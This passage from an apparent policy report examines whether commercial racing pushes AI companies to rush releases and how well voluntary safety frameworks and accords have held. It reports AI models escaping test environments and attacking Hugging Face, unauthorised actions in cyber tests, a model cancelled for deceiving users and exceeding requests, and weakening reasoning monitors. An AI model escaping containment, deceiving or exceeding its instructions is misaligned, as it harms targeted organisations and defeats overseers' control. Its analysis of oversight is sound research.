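Later theorists disagree about whether a greater danger would slow companies down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the players race however large the catastrophe would be. A company loses the same amount in a shared catastrophe whether it or its rival is to blame, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its choice between moving first and letting the rival do so. Fudenberg and Koh reached a different result in 2026, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which builds on their work. In their model, two firms facing a common hazard can keep racing indefinitely when the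 risk is low, but not when it is high.

The answer probably depends mainly on whether one company's restraint makes a disaster less likely. Waiting achieves nothing if a rival will take the same risk next week, but if every release adds its own risk, a company that waits protects itself along with everyone else.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. This seems to contradict the finding that ignorance is safer, probably because the two models describe different situations. In a single race, ignorance removes the temptation to cut corners at the decisive moment. Over a long series of releases, which better describes today's industry, a company that holds back needs to see that its rivals are holding back too. Armstrong and colleagues conceded that secrecy can make trust harder.

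The newer work agrees with the old on the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The finding in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also fits the older model's prediction that weak teams take the most risk. These results show that competition can produce premature releases, but finding out whether it has requires looking at what companies did.

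### Shortened testing at OpenAI

Most of the detailed public evidence of rushed testing concerns OpenAI. In spring 2024 the company was preparing to release GPT-4o, its first big chance to apply its new safety framework. Its leaders had set a May launch date, and testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One of the three people who described the events anonymously said, "We basically failed at the process."

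The company's defence had some merit. A representative of the team that ran the tests said that a week was sufficient, though the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed, and company leaders had agreed in April that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version the team had already tested. The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass. The episode is good evidence that a launch date determined how long OpenAI tested, but weak evidence that GPT-4o was too dangerous to release in May. The representative said that the team had resolved not to repeat the experience, and a spokesperson said that OpenAI would allow more time in future.

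Testing time had shrunk further by April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the change "reckless" and said more powerful models needed greater caution, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

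Testing can be shorter without being worse. OpenAI attributed some of the time saved to automation, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. But people involved in the work described it as less thorough and short of resources. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding misuse tests only on older, less capable models. In such tests, outside experts help to train a model further on specialised data, for example in biology, to see how dangerous it could become. Automation can't explain why OpenAI didn't run these tests on its newer models.

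Several former OpenAI employees have said the company put product releases ahead of safety. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described safety work being rushed to meet a shipping date. According to a Chinese newspaper report, 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, wrote in The Atlantic in October 2026 that the company hurried from one launch to the next without the caution he thought necessary.

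People who resign in protest are not a random sample of the staff, and their complaints often concern a company's culture more than any particular model. Robinson's account has more weight than most because he was directly involved in so many releases. The dismissal of three other employees that month is weaker evidence about release dates. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the employees say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information.

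### The Hugging Face incident

The most direct evidence comes from emails that The New York Times described in September 2026. Months earlier, two employees had warned top executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the company to release the models on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Business Standard, 2026), a reprint of the Times report. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

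OpenAI's models later broke out of their testing environments and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and other organisations. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the incident set off a worldwide debate about AI safety. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable group of AI agents that disregarded its instructions in the same way could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

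OpenAI was slow to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked it whether OpenAI's data had been affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible, and it publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some of those signs had appeared weeks before the attack, and that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

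OpenAI promised to isolate its test environments, restrict their internet access, tighten access to model weights, and use more computing power to monitor the models' written reasoning. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* adds that the security firm CrowdStrike took part in the investigation and that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research wrote independent reports.

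The attack happened during testing and came mainly from an internal research model that OpenAI had never sold, so a rule that only delayed public releases would not have prevented it. Commercial pressure could still have contributed, because the executives said they were hurrying the tests to meet a release date. It is uncertain whether the monitoring that the two employees wanted would have stopped the attack. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a longer Chinese account of the Times report, includes a reply from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said that the company takes every safety concern seriously, had slowed some of its AI development, and knew that it had to improve faster.

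Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models escaped from test environments. In cyber tests, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions. Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). One badly run company therefore can't explain all of these incidents. The competition these companies face could explain why they have had similar problems, but so could their shared ignorance of how highly capable agents behave.

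### Releases that OpenAI delayed or cancelled

Companies sometimes hold back a model despite commercial pressure to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

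OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, only 27 days after announcing the slowdown, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers generally. By then it had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive this rating. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Restricting these capabilities may well have been the right response, but it also allowed OpenAI to start selling the rest of the model within a month.

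The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, then head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back. OpenAI gave up a product that observers had expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

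Several circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had been releasing models at "breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. It therefore still had new products to sell, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI was also under intense public scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident. Customers would have noticed the model's faults too, since few businesses want an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. A better test of restraint would be whether a company holds back a model that pleases every customer but might help someone build a biological weapon.

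OpenAI's delayed share offering is weaker evidence. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out selling shares to the public that year. He said that "everything happening with safety" made the timing ill-advised and that OpenAI felt no pressure to go ahead. The offering could have valued the company at $1 trillion. But Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, when a top consideration was SpaceX's recent offering. SpaceX's shares had jumped and then quickly fallen, and markets were still unsettled in September. OpenAI therefore had good financial reasons to wait, whatever it thought about safety. Staying private also would not free it from competition for customers or pressure from its existing investors.

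### Customers, reputation and the "race to the top"

A company that releases a dangerous model may lose customers as well as gain them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this possibility in a race of many rounds. Teams share the market in proportion to their speed. A team that ignores safety moves faster, but its customers may find out, in which case it earns nothing. If an unsafe team moved twice as fast as its one safe rival, it would get two thirds of the market instead of half. Leaving aside the cost of safety work, it would then earn less on average than by working safely if the chance of discovery exceeded one in four.

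A company is fairly likely to be caught if its model lies to users, and much less likely to be caught if it skips a test for a rare catastrophe that may never happen. Reputation therefore protects customers better than it protects outsiders. It also works slowly. OpenAI had faced critical reports about rushed testing since 2024, and two years later its executives were still telling employees to hurry.

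Amodei believes that companies can strengthen this kind of pressure. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety. In the two-firm example, customers would reward the firm that waited. If this cut the advantage of releasing first from 20 to below 4, both firms would wait. Rivals might also copy a good practice once one company had shown that it was affordable. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, and it has since adopted a voluntary waiting period.

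Anthropic's commercial success shows that a company can spend heavily on safety and remain at the frontier, but it doesn't show that customers choose Anthropic for its caution. They may simply prefer its models. Its spending on safety also didn't keep those models from taking unauthorised actions in tests. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of acting irresponsibly.

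Amodei no longer relies only on setting a good example. In the same essay, he warned that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. He called on governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators, as Anthropic had, and argued for industry-wide limits on the rate of progress. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests that a company slowing down alone would lose some of that advantage.

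### How to tell pressure from misjudgement

A company may release a model too early because its managers see the risk but go ahead anyway under pressure from a deadline or a rival, or because they misjudge the risk and sincerely believe the model is safe. The two cases can look the same from outside.

Dated internal records are the best way to find out whether commercial pressure or misjudgement led to an early release. They can show whether managers set the launch date before they had test results, whether warnings reached the people who made the decision, and what reasons those people gave. The emails that The New York Times described are the strongest evidence of pressure so far, since the executives knew of the concern and responded with a deadline. The events of July look more like misjudgement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, which suggests that it did not yet suspect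 its own models. According to 杨, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic, blamed poor security controls and sloppy training, and thought that other AI companies were not much better.

Patterns across many releases would also help show whether commercial pressure causes early releases. Companies making honest mistakes should sometimes release a model too early and sometimes hold a safe one for too long, whereas pressure pushes only towards early release. If pressure is the cause, testing should get shorter when a rival is about to launch and longer when competition eases. Outside researchers can't check this properly without knowing how long each company tested each model and when it chose the release date.

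A third clue is how a company responds to the idea of a rule that would bind every company. In the two-firm example, a firm that thinks early release is perfectly safe expects 50 whether both firms wait or both release early, so it gains nothing from a rule that makes both wait. A firm that sees the 10 percent risk gains 4 from the same rule. Altman told Fortune that the industry, and ideally foreign governments, should come together on pausing at new levels of capability, and Amodei has also asked for coordination. Executives who saw the danger but felt unable to wait alone would behave this way, but so might the head of a leading company who wanted to keep rivals from catching up. The clue is therefore useful but not decisive.

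The distinction matters because liability is a poor deterrent for a company that underestimates its risks. If managers believe the chance of an accident is 1 percent when it is really 10 percent, they will release early unless the added liability exceeds 1,960, so even full compensation for the outsiders' loss of 400 would not deter them. A fine that was certain to be imposed would need to rise only from 16 to just under 20. An outside evaluator who convinced the managers of the true risk would make ordinary liability effective again. In practice, though, commercial pressure also causes misjudgement. Testers who have one week will miss dangers they might have found in six months, and their managers can then honestly say they saw no reason to wait.

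## What have companies promised, and have they kept their promises?

AI companies have promised to test their models and hold back dangerous ones, in their own frontier safety frameworks and in joint declarations with governments. They have kept many of the easier promises, such as describing what their models can do. They have done worse on promises that could delay a product, and several companies have since rewritten the most demanding one, which was to stop if a model was too dangerous.

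### How a frontier safety framework works

A framework specifies what a company must do next based on what its model can do. OpenAI credits the testing organisation METR with the original proposal, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, and the company's handling of GPT-6 Astra in summer 2026 illustrates each step.

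A company first names the dangerous abilities it will look for, and cybersecurity is one of OpenAI's. For OpenAI to include a risk, the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led trials, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them.

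The company then compares the results with a threshold it wrote in advance. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. Its *Path to Astra* rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity because it could break into many well-protected systems with little human guidance.

OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing a model that crosses the High threshold, and a model that crosses the Critical threshold also needs them during development, so Astra's rating affected work inside the company. By mid-August OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning intended to prepare models for release. It was also keeping its largest planned run of this kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

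OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on whether safeguards are good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises them, but they can override it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), expert reviewers say OpenAI should remove that power. The leaders approved Astra's September release with its strongest cyber capabilities held back.

OpenAI lost training time because of Astra's rating before any customer had used the model, so a framework can have effects. But OpenAI chose the abilities, wrote the thresholds and judged the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research contributed tests of Astra's alignment to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but neither could block the release.

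Safeguards can also become less effective as models improve. InfoQ notes a substantial decline in how well people can monitor Astra by reading its written reasoning, and OpenAI promised more of this monitoring as one of its remedies after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI can also change the framework. In August it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds.

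### From the White House to Seoul

The first big joint promise came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, group the commitments under three duties:

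- Product safety: test models by attacking them (red-teaming), with outside help, and share information about risks.
- Security: protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws.
- Public trust: help people recognise AI-generated content, report what models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

The July version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force, but nobody set up a way to check whether they did.

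The Seoul commitments of May 2024 included a promise, easy for outsiders to check, that each signatory would publish a safety framework before the Paris AI summit in February 2025. When *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* came out in September 2024, only four companies had a framework.

By December 2025, Stelling and colleagues counted twelve published frameworks and named six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no full framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The commitments carried no penalty, so the only consequence for these companies was some damage to their reputations. xAI published its final framework in August 2025, six months late.

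Governments have also settled for less than they first sought. A draft of the June 2026 White House order on early access to models included a 90-day review before release, but the signed version allows 30 days. PPC Land cites a consultant who attributes the delay in signing to industry objections.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which several companies' models had escaped from test environments, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump had that day ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker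 Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
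4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord has no legal force, though its text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". On the day Brockman signed for OpenAI, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed warnings about monitoring.

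The four layers address a real weakness. When Stelling and colleagues examined twelve company frameworks in 2025, seven got no marks for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like a chief risk officer's. A company that carried out the accord in full would have people whose job was to challenge a launch date. But the auditors report to the company's own board, so the public may never learn what they find.

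The Paris Call followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron. Its signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share alerts about serious incidents. Developers committed to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The Call goes further than most AI law by covering these stages, since most AI law concentrates on release.

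The promise on outside testing is much weaker. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that admits few evaluators could plausibly argue that it already complies. The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but this means little in countries without such standards.

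Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's list of 10 November added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not.

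Membership of the four schemes overlaps only partly:

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
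| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four. DeepSeek signed none, so it can compete with the signatories without having to meet the same commitments. This is the free-rider problem the OECD describes.

### The Frontier Model Forum and technical standards

Joint promises rarely specify what counts as an adequate test or safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, is one body working on this. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice and gives its members a place to share information about risks.

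Formal standards bodies have produced more general documents. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helps any organisation identify, assess and reduce the risks of its AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001, from two international standards organisations, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities for managing AI, assess risks and review its own performance, among other things. A company can hire a certifier to confirm that it meets the standard.

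OpenAI names both documents as influences on its approach to frontier risk. Both apply as readily to a bank using a credit-scoring tool as to the developer of a frontier model. Neither specifies how skilled a model must be at designing pathogens before it must not be released. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore shows that a company has a process for managing AI, but is little evidence that a particular model is safe. The Paris signatories plan to develop common technical standards for evaluation, which suggests that the existing ones are not enough.

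Wang and colleagues found that the eight White House signatories with audio or visual models averaged 83.9 percent on their promises to label AI-generated images and sound, higher than the average for any other commitment. An industry coalition probably helped by developing Content Credentials, a precise technical standard for recording where a piece of media came from. Labelling is also fairly cheap and doesn't delay a launch, so this success may not carry over to tests for catastrophic risk.

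### How well companies have documented the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues split the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

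The average score was 53.3 percent, or 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7, and Apple came last with 13.3. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the abstract gives an average of 17 percent. The results text gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores support the lower figure. Eleven companies scored zero, three met two of the three indicators, and the remaining two can have met only one each.

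Weight security matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the hosted version's safeguards. Companies have a fair excuse for some of the low scores, since publishing the details of a defence can help an attacker. That excuse does not apply to rewards for outsiders who find flaws, because the rewards only work if people know about them. Companies averaged 34.4 percent on this measure, and eight scored zero.

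Some points were easy to earn. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models. All 16 also got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Where a promise was vague, companies earned points for almost any relevant effort. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

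The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other companies. This gap is hard to attribute to the forum, because the same six companies were among the seven original signatories. The commitments may have suited their businesses best. Some later signatories did little model development and had few model weights to protect.

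Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal, fit the type of company that signs, and require a public progress report. In these reports, companies could also identify what they changed because of their promises. The scores don't distinguish those changes from work the companies would have done anyway.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the safety organisation SaferAI examined the text of the twelve published frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each one from 0 to 100 percent. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "may consider".

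Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The scores measure how much of a demanding ideal the companies' documents cover, not what share of their promises the companies kept.

A framework combining the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another. The gap was widest in governance, where a combined framework would have scored 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Technical difficulty is a poor explanation for this gap, because companies can name a risk officer or an auditor without a scientific breakthrough.

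Other gaps were harder to close. No company had a real process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed, and measures against loss of control were mostly research plans. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. A threshold at "severe" harm means little if the company hasn't said how likely or how large a harm it would tolerate, and outsiders can't tell whether it has quietly raised the limit.

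The rankings are less reliable than these general findings. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent because it looked beyond the frameworks. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

For the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, the latest independent index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public material and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

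Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's grading of AI companies, despite being based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules. The best grade for sharing information was a B+, but no company did better than a D+ on existential safety. The institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI, and some of its reviewers run advocacy groups, so a panel with other priorities might have weighted the areas differently.

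### Disclosure and conduct

All three studies depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful company that publishes little will score worse than a careless one with good documents. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, which made the comparison fairer but left out the evidence most likely to embarrass a company.

OpenAI got the top score in the study, which covers 2024, the year it squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. It still got full marks for red-teaming because the indicators measured whether it tested and for which risks, not whether a week was enough. It failed five indicators, including one on whether it empowered its trust and safety teams, which fits what employees were saying at the time.

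The AI Safety Index has a similar limitation, because a company can run a wide range of tests and still fail to contain the model being tested. The index's reviewers placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of the breadth of its tests and its work with outside testers. Six weeks after the index stopped collecting evidence, Hugging Face disclosed the attack by models that OpenAI was testing.

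xAI provides a simpler case of a broken promise. Its framework committed it to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually publish them. Anyone could see that the document was missing. Checking whether a company monitors its models at night, or listens to its own testers, takes access to the company, such as the embedded evaluators Anthropic has agreed to admit.

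### Promises that companies loosened

Anthropic made the best-known change to a safety promise. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures cannot keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, no longer contains that commitment. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

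GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the rewrite turned some protections, such as a demanding level of security against theft by state-backed hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry, but did not lower any safeguard already in place. The rewrite added regular Risk Reports, which assess Anthropic's overall risk, and a list of non-binding safety goals. Anthropic also promised to match a rival's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same.

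In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer gave any weight to safety promises from AI companies. The policy was voluntary, so Anthropic was free to amend it, and it did so openly. But a promise to stop is only valuable if it holds when stopping would hurt the company, and the employees, customers and legislators who had relied on Anthropic's promise learned that it would not.

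Anthropic's reason for the change also fits the two-firm example, in which a firm that waits alone earns 16 less than it could. A company that sincerely wants to be careful may conclude that acting alone would lose it its place at the frontier and make nobody safer. This is a strong argument for a rule that binds everyone, but a weaker excuse for having made the promise, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023.

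OpenAI had already made some of its safeguards depend on what its rivals do. In a clause added in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

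The conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards secretly or without limit. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and the least careful developer can trigger the process. If several companies adopted similar clauses, one reckless release could lower safeguards across the industry. Stelling and colleagues warn that this can happen when companies measure their risk against competitors. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards pushes safeguards up instead, but only where the better safeguard costs about the same.

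According to Fortune (2025), the same OpenAI update also drew criticism for making it voluntary, rather than mandatory, to test whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

xAI removed its limits altogether. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber abilities. The final framework appeared the next month without them. A draft is not a binding promise, and the timing does not prove that Grok 4's results caused the change. But a threshold is of little use if a company can delete it after a model has crossed it.

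The Future of Life Institute found that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their own red lines, and had gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that the voluntary system started to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

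Companies have not always become less cautious in practice when they weakened their written commitments. In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but later postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Both delays were short and came at a time of intense public scrutiny, but they show that a company may do more than it has promised.

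### The case for voluntary standards

Voluntary standards have had one clear advantage over law in that they were in place sooner. Anthropic published its first framework two years before California enacted SB 53, and companies were testing for biological and cyber risks while legislators were still deciding how to define a frontier model. If companies had waited for a statute, they would have released several generations of models without publicly explaining how they handled catastrophic risk.

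Companies can also revise a framework quickly. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July, while SB 1047 would have kept its outdated computation threshold until 2027. Some revisions have strengthened frameworks. Google DeepMind, for example, extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal deployment.

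Companies that can revise their standards quickly can loosen them as easily as tighten them. Stelling and colleagues found that outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes a changelog and explained its thinking when it announced version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), so its critics could debate the decision without having to uncover it first.

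Legislators have also taken much of their material from companies' voluntary practices. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the kind of frameworks that companies had invented, and companies can use similar documents to show that they comply with European law. If a legislature wants to require outside testing, it can point to a company that already allows it, and other companies will find it harder to call the requirement impractical.

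This defence is strongest if voluntary standards lead to binding rules. In 2023 the companies said their White House commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them. Five of those companies agreed in the September 2026 accord that it may "eventually" make sense to turn its measures into law.

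## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

American chemical makers, nuclear operators, airlines and stockbrokers wrote their own rules long before AI companies did, and researchers have had decades to measure the results. Self-regulation worked best where well-informed outsiders could inspect a company and a bad report had serious consequences for it. It achieved much less where companies set their own targets and assessed their own performance.

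### Chemicals: a code without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the closest precedent for the frontier safety frameworks. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Trade associations rarely police their dues-paying members. The researcher Jennifer Nash observes that they have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

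The main American chemical industry association launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s and required every member to adopt it. The programme listed more than 100 management practices, such as continually reducing waste, but set no pollution limits for plants. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

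*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. It used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. The sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996.

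Members polluted more than non-members of the same size and type. They also improved no faster, and in some estimates more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great progress while lagging behind companies that had made no commitments.

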